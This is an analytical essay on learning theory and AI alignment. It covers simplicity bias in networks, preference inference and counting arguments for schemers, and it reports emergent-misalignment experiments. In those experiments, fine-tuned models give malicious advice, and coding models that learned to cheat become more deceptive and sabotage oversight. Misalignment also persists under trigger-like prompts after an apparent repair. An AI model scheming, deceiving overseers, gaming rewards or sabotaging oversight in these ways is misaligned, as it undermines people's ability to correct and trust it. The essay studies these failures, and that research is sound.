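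Convolutional networks are designed for images in which neighbouring pixels are related and a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Goldblum and colleagues trained these networks on tables of data about topics like advertising clicks and airline delays. They turned each row into a small image, with one feature per pixel and zeros in the rest. Neighbouring pixels in these images have no special relation, yet the networks classified unseen rows well.

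The explanation they offer is a bound that gives a classifier of complexity K a prior weight of about 2^(−K). With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training examples, every classifier satisfies:

> true error ≤ training error + √( (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

The compressed size of a trained network can be used in place of K. If a network is trained on 50,000 examples and compresses to 500 bytes (4,000 bits), its true error is at most 17 percentage points above its training error, with probability 0.95. On the tabular datasets, the bound was close to the measured error, so compressibility alone accounts for most of the networks' success.

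This bound holds in every world, including the disorderly ones, as long as the training examples and future cases are drawn independently from the same distribution. It does not conflict with the no-free-lunch theorems. When the labels are random and the data plentiful, short classifiers have training errors near chance and the bound gives no useful guarantee. The guarantee is strong when some short classifier fits the data, and the user can tell which case applies from the training error.

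Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, points out that the prior in such a bound need not match the process that generated the data, or even include the true rule. A bad choice only makes the bound loose. This partly answers Wolpert's demand that users show that the true distribution suits their algorithm, because they can instead choose a prior in advance and check how tight the bound is. Wolpert's general objection to such bounds would still apply.

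Wilson, who also co-wrote the work on image networks and tables, explains the success of deep learning by what he calls "soft inductive biases". A learner can keep a very large hypothesis class and merely prefer the simpler members when several fit the data equally well. He illustrates this with a polynomial with terms up to the 150th power and a penalty that grows with the power. It fits both simple and complicated curves reasonably well, and it can also fit pure noise exactly.

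Goldblum and colleagues applied the same idea to two image classifiers, the small GoogLeNet and the large ViT-B/16. They mixed the two networks' outputs and penalised the weight given to the larger one. The table gives the percentage of test images that each classified correctly. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs than the other two datasets.

| Classifier | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
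|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 93.8 | 75.2 | 69.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 72.0 | 48.1 | 81.1 |
| Mixture that favours GoogLeNet | 93.9 | 72.0 | 81.1 |

The mixture matched the better network on two datasets and fell three points short on CIFAR-100. A mixture with another large network, Swin-B, came within half a point of the better network on all three. Each mixture counts as a single learner here, and it did well on all three datasets, although each of its parts alone would have failed on at least one.

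### Simple sequences in language models

To test language models, Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from arithmetic expressions that combine the number 2 and the position i by addition, multiplication and integer division. The expression (2 + i) × i, for example, gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They measured a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest code for an expression that generates it, which a computer can find by exhaustive search because the expression language is small. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, assigned exponentially lower probability to sequences as their complexity rose. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, assigned simple sequences higher probability than much smaller versions did.

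GPT-3 could have acquired this preference from its training text, so the researchers also tested untrained GPT-2 models. They generated a million strings of ten binary symbols from fresh random initialisations. They measured a string's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it by repetition, so 0000000000 has complexity 1 and 0101010101 has complexity 2. Strings of low complexity came up exponentially more often. The untrained networks' accuracy at predicting the next symbol averaged one half over all 1,024 strings, but was higher on simple ones.

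The bias of untrained networks is much weaker on longer strings. The researchers drew 100,000 strings of 100 symbols from each source. Uniformly random strings had a mean complexity of 98.36, and the table gives the means for GPT-2.

| Size of GPT-2 | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 98.00 | 60.81 |
| Medium | 97.99 | 48.41 |
| Large | 98.00 | 46.34 |

The difference between 98.00 and 98.36 is too large to be chance with so many strings, but it is only about a third of a symbol. Nearly all the simplicity of the trained models' strings comes from training on human text, so the result is better evidence that text is orderly, and that models learn this order in training, than that it comes from the architecture. The measure is also crude. It gives a string of 99 zeros followed by a one the maximum complexity of 100, because no shorter block produces the string by repetition, so the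 figures may understate how simple the untrained models' output is.

### Weakening the bias

Networks biased towards order might do well on orderly data without the bias being the cause. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* by changing the strength of the bias.

They studied functions that give a yes-or-no answer to each string of seven bits. There are 128 such strings and therefore 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, functions. They sampled the parameters of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. They estimated each function's complexity with a Lempel-Ziv measure, related to the methods file compressors use. In this type of network, drawing the initial parameters from a wider range weakens the bias towards simple functions. The researchers trained a strongly biased and a weakly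 biased version on 64 inputs until they made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random starting points.

The comparison included an unbiased learner, which picks uniformly at random among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training data and did no better than chance. When the target was simple, the strongly biased network made far fewer errors than the weakly biased one. When the target was very complex, both did badly. All three learners would have the same average error if every possible target were weighted equally.

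The researchers estimate that even the weakly biased network was about 10²⁵ times more likely to compute one of the simplest functions than an average one. This bias was not enough, because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. In the strongly biased network, the probability of each function roughly halves with each extra bit, which offsets the doubling, so complex functions as a group have no advantage. If the probability fell by only a third per bit, functions 50 bits more complex would together be about 1.8 million times as probable as the simpler ones, and training would usually find a complex one.

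*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version, describes similar experiments with images. Networks learned from 1,000 handwritten digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, and they made more errors on new images as the researchers weakened their bias toward simple functions. When the researchers corrupted a quarter or half of the digits' labels, which makes the target more complex, the strongly biased network's advantage shrank. These problems are too large for the exact calculations that are possible with seven-bit functions, so the argument that the same mechanism is at work relies on the similar pattern of results.

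Mingard and colleagues think that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from inductive biases well beyond a preference for simplicity. They also infer something about "the structure of the natural world" from the networks' success on a broad range of scientific problems. That inference applies only to the kinds of problems on which networks have succeeded.

### What theory promises in simple worlds

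Mathematical results on simple worlds are older than these experiments. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, start from a prior that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It weights each world by, roughly, the probability that a computer would output it when given random coin tosses as its program, so a world that a short program can produce gets a lot of weight. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* defends this prior as a compromise between Epicurus, who advised keeping every theory that fits the observations, and William of Ockham, who advised keeping only the simplest.

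Lattimore and Hutter first show that, under this prior, some learner has an expected error below one half on unseen inputs, provided there are enough inputs and all but a fixed number of them are in the training data. They call this result "extremely weak" because the error could be only slightly below one half.

Their second result is stronger and does not assume that worlds follow the prior. The learner picks the simplest labelling that fits the training data. Let n be the number of inputs, θ the fraction that a random choice puts in the training data, and K(f) the complexity of the true labelling f. If n is large, θ is small and the list of inputs is itself simple, the error on unseen inputs is at most roughly:

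> 2 K(f) / (θn)

With a million inputs, a tenth of them in the training data, and a true labelling that takes 1,000 bits to describe, this comes to about 2 per cent. The approximation leaves out constants that Lattimore and Hutter put at around 100 to 500 bits each.

The bound applies to every labelling of a given complexity, so it is a worst-case guarantee over a set W of simple worlds. It is compatible with the no-universal-learner theorem because that theorem's proof needs every labelling of some set of inputs to be possible. Only about 2¹⁰⁰¹ of the 2^1,000,000 labellings of a million inputs have a complexity of 1,000 bits or less.

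The guarantee depends on how people choose the training data. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of 16 inputs, written 0000 to 1111, where the right answer is the first bit. If the learner sees only the first eight inputs, every answer it sees is 0, and the simplest rule that fits is probably "always 0", which is wrong on every remaining input. If coin tosses decide which inputs the learner sees, it will very likely find the right rule. They doubt that even the best algorithm would do well without good training data, including when the prior is correct. An AI system that learns from this year's requests and answers next year's may be closer to the learner that saw only the first eight inputs.

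Simplicity helps less in optimisation. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, by Tom Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, gives each function a weight proportional to 2^(−K) and shows that some algorithms then outperform others when there are enough candidates. The proof compares two functions that are 1 at a single candidate and 0 everywhere else. If the 1 is at the first candidate, a program of fixed length describes the function for any number of candidates. For at least one other position among N candidates, the description needs at least log₂ N − 1 bits. The two functions have the same values in different places but different probabilities, which is enough for some algorithms to perform better than others.

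Everitt and colleagues also show that the gain is limited, since the expected number of tries any computable algorithm needs to find the best candidate still grows in proportion to N. A short program can simulate the algorithm on every function and output the one on which it does worst. That function is therefore not much more complex than the algorithm, so it keeps a fixed share of the weight however large N becomes. The share may be tiny, perhaps 2^(−100) for an algorithm with a 100-bit description. The bound would then require only one try among 10³⁰ candidates, and Everitt and colleagues consider it mainly of theoretical interest.

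A second argument applies even to algorithms that no computer could run. "Needle-in-a-haystack" functions, which have a single 1 among zeros, are all simple. With a million candidates, about 20 bits specify the position of the 1 and a fixed number of bits specify the rest. But if every position is equally probable, any search needs about 500,000 tries on average, because each 0 rules out only one position. A tester looking for the one request in a million on which an AI system misbehaves may have the same difficulty, even if the system's behaviour has a very short description.

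### The limits of the evidence

Complexity depends on the chosen language. Switching languages changes the complexity of any object by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. The constant hardly matters for a string of a million bits, but it can reverse the ranking of short strings. Any particular string is simple in a language that has a one-symbol command for printing it. Lattimore and Hutter expect such effects to disappear for natural languages once there are more than about 1,000 inputs. The eight kinds of oatmeal and the ten kinds of request are far below that size, so whether one of those worlds is simpler than another depends on the choice of language, and choosing a language is close to choosing a prior.

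No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Compressing a dataset gives an upper limit on its complexity, so researchers can show that a dataset is simple but not that it is complex. A dataset that nobody can compress may be random, or it may have a short program that nobody has found. A real network may also fail to learn something of low complexity. Lattimore and Hutter describe a learner that would predict the person who takes answers from a strong cipher's output, but that learner is incomputable. Goldblum and colleagues add that transformers, the architecture behind current language models, do a limited amount of computation per input and so cannot carry out many simple algorithms.

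The choice of datasets may matter more. People assembled the tables and image collections because they expected the inputs to predict the labels, so the collections leave out problems like predicting lottery numbers. Goldblum and colleagues describe several of their experiments as proofs of concept and accept that the pattern may not hold for all datasets. The evidence shows that equal weights are a bad description of the problems people choose to give to neural networks, but it is much weaker for problems that nobody has thought worth collecting data on.

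None of the experiments used verdicts on an AI system's conduct, but the compression test would work on such verdicts. Suppose overseers judge 1,000 requests, half acceptable and half not, and a rule that takes 200 bits to state gets 900 of them right. Given the rule, recording the verdicts takes about 470 more bits, for a total of a little under 700 instead of 1,000. If the verdicts were uniformly random, the chance of saving at least 300 bits would be at most about one in 10⁹⁰. This result would support predictions about further requests of the same kind, but not about kinds the overseers had never judged. The simplest policy that fits the verdicts also may not be the one the overseers want. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that simple solutions to hard problems tend to rely on superficial features that are reliable only in the training context.

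## Why a bias towards simplicity does not settle alignment

A learner that prefers simple answers does well on orderly problems, but this helps an alignment researcher less than it seems to. Bounds like Lattimore and Hutter's limit how often a learner is wrong on cases of the kind it trained on. If two rules give the same answers in all such cases, the bounds do not show which one the learner has acquired, and the rules may give very different answers in other cases.

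A reader's comment on Belrose and Pope's *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) describes an example from Langosco and colleagues, who trained a system to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand edge of the level. The system learned to go right rather than to collect the coin. Both rules earn the full score on every such level, so training on more of these levels could have made the system a better player without changing its goal.

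### Wrong beliefs and wrong aims

Gyges reports that Yudkowsky claimed in 2022 that "capabilities generalize further than alignment". One reason to expect this is that feedback corrects wrong beliefs more readily than wrong aims. Suppose the game-playing system misjudges how far it can jump. It falls into gaps whether it is heading for the coin or the right-hand wall, so it loses points on ordinary levels and training corrects the mistake. If it heads for the wall instead of the coin, it loses points only on levels where the coin is away from the wall.

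If one level in 50 separates the two aims, 1,000 training levels will almost certainly include some that do. If only one in a million does, they will almost certainly include none, and training then gives no reason to prefer the coin to the wall. Random tests usually miss a rare disaster for the same reason.

This difference between beliefs and aims persists after training. A system that keeps learning can correct its beliefs without anyone's help, because failed predictions show up as errors. A wrong aim produces no such error when the system achieves it, so somebody has to notice what the system is pursuing, object to it and change it.

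Still, the difference is one of degree. A self-driving car that has never driven on black ice may model it wrongly, with no feedback to correct the error. And people can often correct a system's aim easily once they know which situations would reveal it. In the coin game, placing the coin at random in a couple of per cent of training levels was enough to do so. The commenter points out that this success was not inevitable, since an astronomical number of strange policies would also have fitted the randomised levels. The system learned to seek the coin, presumably because the strange policies are more complicated. A bias towards simplicity therefore helps alignment when the data rule out every aim simpler than the intended one, which is sometimes impossible.

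### Any behaviour fits any preferences

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an AI system that tries to infer what a person wants from what they do. They assume that the system already knows the person's *policy* π, which specifies what the person would do in every possible situation, so it has nothing more to learn from observing the person.

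The system has to split the policy π into two parts. A *reward function* R gives each action in each situation a value between −1 and 1, and represents what the person wants. A *planner* p turns any reward function into a policy, and represents how the person chooses, including their biases and lapses. The pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's behaviour if p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann first show that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. This holds because p can be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. So behaviour alone does not rule out any preferences.

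For example, suppose Anna buys crisps from a machine at work every afternoon, although she says she is trying to eat healthily. The table gives four accounts of her behaviour.

| What Anna wants | How she chooses | What a helper who believed this would do |
|---|---|---|
| Health more than crisps | Sensibly, except when snacks are within reach | Move the machine |
| To do exactly what she does | Perfectly | Keep the machine stocked |
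| To avoid doing exactly what she does | As badly as possible | Stop her from doing anything she usually does |
| Nothing | By fixed habit | Anything at all |

All four accounts predict the same actions in every situation, including what Anna would say if asked about the crisps, so no further observation can distinguish them.

To show how much harm this ignorance could do, Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a theorem about corrupted rewards from Everitt and colleagues. The *regret* of a policy is the difference between the value of the best possible policy and its own value, both measured by the true reward function. Whatever policy the AI system follows, there is a reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible:

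> max_R Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max_{π′, R} Reg(π′, R)

Suppose a reward function R allows the largest possible regret. If the system's policy has value V under R, its regret is the highest possible value under R minus V. If the person's true reward function is instead −R, the best policy is the one that R ranks lowest, so the system's regret is V minus the lowest possible value under R. These two regrets add up to the largest possible regret, so at least one of them must be at least half of it.

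Like the no-universal-learner theorem, this result does not assign weights to possible worlds. It assumes that every reward function is possible, and one can reply that some are far more plausible than others. In ordinary learning problems, people usually make this reply precise with a preference for simple explanations.

### Why Occam's razor fails here

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an account by the Kolmogorov complexity of the pair (p, R). No compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself, since a short program can recover π by applying p to R. But short programs can also turn π into the last three accounts of Anna. For the second account, for instance, the program gives a reward of 1 to whatever π does and 0 to everything else, and adds a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. If c is the length of the longest of these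 short programs, then approximately:

> K(any compatible pair) ≥ K(π) − c
>
> K(each of the last three accounts) ≤ K(π) + c

The three degenerate accounts are therefore among the simplest possible explanations of her behaviour.

The sensible account is probably more complex, because it has to specify exactly how Anna's choices depart from what would be good for her. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to specify the size of this effect and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The sensible account also depends on who is judging. American and Indian participants in one study gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and participants in another sometimes changed their minds about which choice was rational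 after hearing an argument.

Only informal arguments support the conjecture that the sensible account is more complex. Proving it would require a formal definition of "sensible", and anyone who had one would already have solved most of the problem.

If a prior weights each account by 2^(−K), where K is the account's complexity in bits, and the sensible account takes 100 more bits than a degenerate one, then the degenerate one is about 10³⁰ times as probable. No data can change that ratio, because both accounts predict the same behaviour.

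On another account, Anna's preferences are the exact opposite of the sensible ones. Let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of any reward function before applying p. Then −p applied to −R gives p(R), which is π. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this account has about the same complexity as the sensible one. A difference of 10 bits could still make the simpler account about 1,000 times as probable as the other, but the theorem doesn't show which is simpler. An AI system that adopted the reversed account would predict Anna's behaviour perfectly and work against her at every opportunity.

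Like other claims about complexity, these results depend on the programming language. They hold only for "reasonable" languages, in which operations like reversing a sign take little code. Someone could design a language that favours the sensible account, but they would first have to know which account that is.

People do infer each other's preferences all the time, as the new nurse does with patients, and most of Anna's colleagues would choose the first account without hesitation. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and point out that their theorem applies to people too. They conclude that people must share assumptions, beyond a preference for simplicity, that they did not learn from observation. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a small set of them, together with enough data, would be sufficient to infer the rest.

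The reply removes much of the practical difficulty. Predicting how people would describe Anna's wishes is an ordinary learning problem with checkable answers, and a bias towards simplicity helps with it as much as with any other. But data cannot establish that Anna really wants what people, or Anna on reflection, would say she wants. A developer can openly assume this and include the assumption in the definition of W, the set of worlds an alignment guarantee covers. The assumption is probably safe enough for crisps, but less so where cultures disagree or where the same person gives different answers on different days.

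### Counting schemers

Even if overseers' wishes were perfectly clear, training might produce a system with some other aim. A *schemer* is an AI system that behaves well in training in order to pursue a different aim later. It would behave like a system with the intended aim on any data it recognised as training data, so varying the data, for example by moving the coin, might not work.

*Counting arguments*, like the ones about goals that Gyges criticises, are meant to show that such systems are likely. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) describes a general form in which Xs are more likely than Ys if there are many more Xs and no strong reason to expect a Y. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith set out a version for schemers in his report *Scheming AIs*. A system that does not scheme needs fairly specific aims to do well in training, but a schemer can have almost any long-term aim,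 because doing well in training serves nearly all of them. There are therefore "more" schemers, and other things being equal we should expect training to select one.

Belrose and Pope object that the reasoning behind Yao's count would rule out successful learning of any kind, which is the same problem that digit recognition poses for it. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are about 10 to the power of 430 million ways to assign an answer to every pair. The network trained on 992 problems, and about 10 to the power of 430,096,561 of the possible assignments give the right answers to all 992. Nearly all of these get almost everything else wrong, yet the network did well on new problems.

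Real networks can represent the bad assignments. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for doing badly on held-out examples. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on the training data but scored below 53 per cent on new data, where guessing gets 50. Ordinary training reached 98.5 per cent. Many of the bad networks lay close to the good one in the space of possible settings, so ordinary training could have reached them but did not.

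Belrose and Pope blame the counting argument's error on the *principle of indifference*, which gives every outcome the same probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. As with histories and frequencies of tasty bowls, the result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. They put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Their objection to the counting argument cannot support such a low figure, because refuting an argument for scheming is not evidence against scheming. Their evidence against it is a few brief remarks about inductive bias. For example, they note that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change a little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour abruptly in response to subtle signs that nobody could stop it.

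They also doubt that an AI system has an aim apart from its patterns of behaviour. On their view, a system that behaves properly in all the situations it is likely to meet is aimed at the right things in every sense that matters, so training only has to produce such a system. The coin-game system behaved properly as long as its levels were like those in training. The view is reassuring only if the situations a system meets after release are similar enough to the ones in training.

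### What to count

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who has argued that deceptive systems are likely, replied in the comments that the essay is wrong about what to count. He thinks a counting argument should give simple functions more weight than complicated ones, because many more networks correspond to each simple function.

We can model a network as a file of a million bits, in which a program occupies some of the bits and the rest can hold anything. In the addition example, a table of the 992 training answers takes at least 14,000 bits, while a program that adds might take 1,000. The adding program leaves about 13,000 more bits free, so files that add outnumber files that merely store the answers by a factor of about 2^13,000. By this count, we should expect generalisation.

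The same count can be applied to schemers. Suppose it takes k bits to specify the intended aim, and m bits to specify the planning that makes a system with some other aim behave well in training. The bits that describe the schemer's own aim can have almost any value, so they count as free. If everything else is equal:

> (number of schemers) / (number of systems with the intended aim) ≈ 2^(k − m)

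Schemers are about 10³⁰ times as numerous if k = 300 and m = 200, and about 10³⁰ times as rare if the values are swapped. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether k or m is larger, and nobody has measured either.

One commenter argues that m is small for any powerful AI system, because such a system must already be able to plan ahead and model other people. The commenter concedes that deception takes more computation than honesty, since a deceiver has to keep track of both the truth and its story. A bias towards quick computation would therefore count against schemers, though the commenter thinks this effect could be tiny. However, k could also be small if a network that has learned to predict human text already represents what people want, because training would then only have to point to it.

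Another commenter asks what counting possible aims adds once they are weighted by simplicity. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every possible value for its bias is wrong, but we can be confident that the true value is close to 0.6. Defenders of the counting argument answer that under any reasonable weighting, aims that fit the training data but differ from what we want still far outweigh the aims we want. The commenter replies that image classifiers and language assistants work, even though nobody can derive their success from an analysis of network training either.

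*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* draws a distinction that both sides can accept. A misaligned AI system may search for ways round its overseers' precautions, so a single gap can be fatal. Training does not search for a system that will deceive people, so the risk of getting one depends on how common such systems are among those training might find, rather than on whether any exist. If half of the systems training might find were aligned, it would have an even chance of producing an aligned one.

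### What training prefers when the data leave a choice

Researchers can investigate part of this dispute by training a system on data that fit two different policies and seeing which one it learns.

Jan Betley and colleagues did this, at first by accident, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 Python programming requests with answers that contained security flaws. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. The data fit both a narrow policy of writing flawed code and otherwise behaving as before, and a broad policy of acting maliciously in general. After the training, the model gave malicious answers to some questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear when the training code was secure or when the examples presented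 the flaws as educational. The flawed code alone therefore can't explain the effect, and the apparent intention behind the code seems to matter.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeats the comparison with four families of models, two from OpenAI and two from the Qwen series. Each model answered eight open-ended questions 30 times. In all four families, the alignment score fell after training on insecure code.

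In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight areas, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. They used 6,000 questions in each area and tested the models on 44 prompts that might elicit harmful answers. Models trained on bad advice in any one area became broadly misaligned, while those trained on good advice did not. After training on incorrect car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice.

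Wang and colleagues also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by reinforcement learning, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The trained models again became broadly misaligned, although a score gives a model far less information than a complete example answer. The researchers infer that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has a representation of it. This matters for the count of schemers because an aim that the network already represents takes few bits to select.

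They looked for that representation with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into separate features. Of 2.1 million features, they selected the ten that most strongly controlled misaligned behaviour, and the most effective corresponded to a "toxic persona". Artificially strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

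Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues argue in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026) that it is easier to make a model broadly misaligned than to confine its misbehaviour to one task. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues varied the learning schedule during one narrow fine-tuning and found no strong case of a model that fitted the training data equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere. This is weak evidence that the narrow solution is hard to reach, because they could have missed a schedule that works.

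The misbehaviour is broad but uneven. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, predicted where it would appear before doing any fine-tuning. They took 822 questions that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way, and measured how far the original model's internal activity on each question was from its average activity on the training prompts. They then fine-tuned the model and scored how harmful its answers were. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, so questions closer to the training data tended to draw more harmful answers. For the original models, the average was −0.07.

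The format of the data also matters. When Li and colleagues put the same content in another format, for instance by turning bad medical advice into code, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5 per cent on average.

They use these results to dispute the idea that a model simply acquires an evil persona. When they instructed the original models to be evil, the answers were more harmful on average, but harmfulness showed no consistent relation to distance. They also tested a claim by Soligo and colleagues that models misaligned by different datasets share a single internal direction of misalignment. A model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48 per cent of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered the rate to 1.30 per cent, but removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28 per cent.

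Distance is a less reliable predictor for individual questions than the correlation of −0.73 suggests. Li and colleagues averaged the scores within groups of up to 20 questions and reported the correlation for the network layer where it was strongest. The scores came from an AI judge and had a correlation of only 0.60 with human ratings of the same answers. Adding a few random tokens to a question could also make the answers considerably more or less harmful, and distance did not reliably predict those changes.

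These experiments support Belrose and Pope on one point, that the misbehaviour is nothing like a random draw from the space of possible aims. Models extend the examples in ways that people can partly predict. But the policy that training tends to produce may not be the one the trainer intended, even when a narrower policy fits the data equally well. The experiments don't show how likely scheming is, because these models misbehave openly when researchers test them.

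The same preference for broad solutions could help alignment, since good conduct in a few areas might also spread to others. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning a misaligned model on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed its misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) casts some doubt on how easily such repairs work. In its experiments too, a few good examples at first seemed to restore alignment almost at once, but this was largely an effect of differences in answer length. Once the lengths were similar, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

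It is also unclear how much of this applies to ordinary training. According to *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Minder and colleagues argue that narrow datasets are an unrealistic stand-in for full training and that researchers should mix in harmless data. Wang and colleagues found a weaker effect in more natural settings. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but did not become broadly misaligned.

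*Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports an attempt to repair a GPT-4o model that was misaligned after training on insecure code. The model was trained further on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. Its rate of misaligned answers on the standard test questions was then close to zero, so a developer who ran only that test would have had no reason to train it further. But when the instructions at the start of the conversation resembled the original coding data, the model still gave a substantial number of misaligned answers to two of the eight questions.

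## Adversaries, irreversible mistakes and objections that need only a few worlds

The repaired GPT-4o's results on the standard test questions were consistent with two worlds, one in which the repair had worked and one in which it had not. These two worlds are enough to argue that the results could not justify a release. Pointing out that the real world is far from uniform does not rebut this argument, because both worlds are orderly and both were realistic possibilities.

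### Two doors

Suppose someone has to open one of two doors. In world A the left door is fatal and the right one is safe, and in world B it is the other way round. They have no evidence beforehand about which world they are in.

Any method of choosing opens the left door with some probability p, so the chance of disaster is p in world A and 1 − p in world B. These chances add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. Tossing a fair coin makes both exactly 1/2, and no method has a better worst case.

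The argument uses no weights on the worlds. A bias towards simplicity doesn't help either, because A and B differ only in which door has which label, so their shortest descriptions have nearly the same length.

Evidence does help. Suppose that listening at the doors points to the safe one 90 per cent of the time, in either world. Someone who follows the sound has a 10 per cent chance of disaster in both. Going by the majority of five independent attempts brings it below 1 per cent. In general, let d measure how differently the evidence is distributed in the two worlds, from 0 if it looks the same in both to 1 if it never does (statisticians call this the total variation distance). Then:

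> P(disaster in A) + P(disaster in B) ≥ 1 − d

Beliefs also matter, because someone who gives world B a probability of one in a thousand will open the right door and, by their own estimate, run a one-in-a-thousand risk. The bound of 1/2 still holds for the worse of the two worlds, but they have a reason not to care much about that world.

The case also assumes that both doors are dangerous. If the chooser can stay in the hall with only a modest loss, disaster is avoidable in both worlds. A developer who withholds an AI system loses its benefits if the system is good and loses nothing if it is bad, so the worst-case argument favours withholding. The argument does rule out guaranteeing both safety and benefit. Only a developer who believes that holding back would be disastrous, perhaps because a rival will release something worse, faces two fatal doors.

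### Mistakes that learning cannot repair

The first guess in the oatmeal problem has the same structure, because there is no data yet and either answer may be wrong. But a wrong guess there ruins only one breakfast. An *irreversible mistake* is an action that causes a loss no later learning can recover. Learning theorists call the resulting situation a "trap".

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives the two-door case for an agent that learns by acting and receiving rewards. In one environment, the agent earns 1 in every round as long as it takes action a. If it ever takes action b, it moves to a state where it earns 0 forever, whatever it does. A second environment is the same with a and b swapped.

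An agent's regret is its loss compared with the best policy. If the agent starts with action a with probability p, its regret over T rounds is about (1 − p)T in the first environment and about pT in the second. In at least one of them, its regret is therefore at least about T/2, which is 500 over 1,000 rounds and 500,000 over a million.

Now suppose that the agent loses only one round's reward by taking the wrong action and can then go back. After one mistake, it knows which environment it is in, so its regret never exceeds 1. After 1,000 rounds it has lost at most a thousandth of the available reward, and that fraction keeps shrinking. When theorists say that an agent can learn an environment, they usually mean that its average loss per round approaches zero. No algorithm can achieve that in both of Kosoy's environments.

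Most published guarantees avoid the problem by assumption. Some assume there are no traps. Others divide time into episodes, and either return the agent to its starting point after each one or compare it with the policy that would be best given the mistakes it has already made. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed for sufficiently general episodic guarantees end up entering every trap they encounter. This hardly matters in a video game, but it is unacceptable in surgery or spaceflight unless a simulation can reproduce everything relevant.

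Kosoy's later overview, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), adds two complications. Interactions with other agents are often irreversible, because those agents remember them. Ignorance is also only part of the problem, because when traps are possible, approximately optimal planning is NP-hard even for an agent that knows the exact probabilities of a few simple candidate worlds.

### Agents that try everything and agents that try nothing

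A weaker standard is *asymptotic optimality*, which requires that in every computable world an agent eventually does as well as any agent could from the position it has got itself into. An agent caught in a trap it can't escape meets this standard, because no agent could do better from there.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that an agent in a dangerous world cannot safely meet even this requirement. They assume that no course of action in the true world brings close to the maximum reward forever. Then, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that the agent stops getting recognisable opportunities to bring it about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or so restricted that it could not destroy itself if it tried.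 They call the latter incapacitation, since anything as capable as a person can normally destroy itself.

The proof relies on worlds that the agent can never rule out. Suppose the agent has pressed a risky button 20 times and plans never to press it again. Some computable world matches the real one exactly so far, but in that world the 21st press brings maximum reward forever. An agent that never pressed again would do badly there, which would violate its guarantee of doing well in every computable world. So it must press again, and the same reasoning applies to the 22nd press. If each press has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 1,000 presses is about 0.004 per cent.

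As a child, one of the three wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely but could never settle the question, and he sensibly did not try.

Agents that meet the standard exist in theory, so this result, unlike the no-free-lunch theorems, concerns a guarantee that can be achieved but that nobody should want.

This counts against premise 3 of the objection. An agent built to do well in every possible world has to keep testing whether the next dangerous act will turn out to be beneficial.

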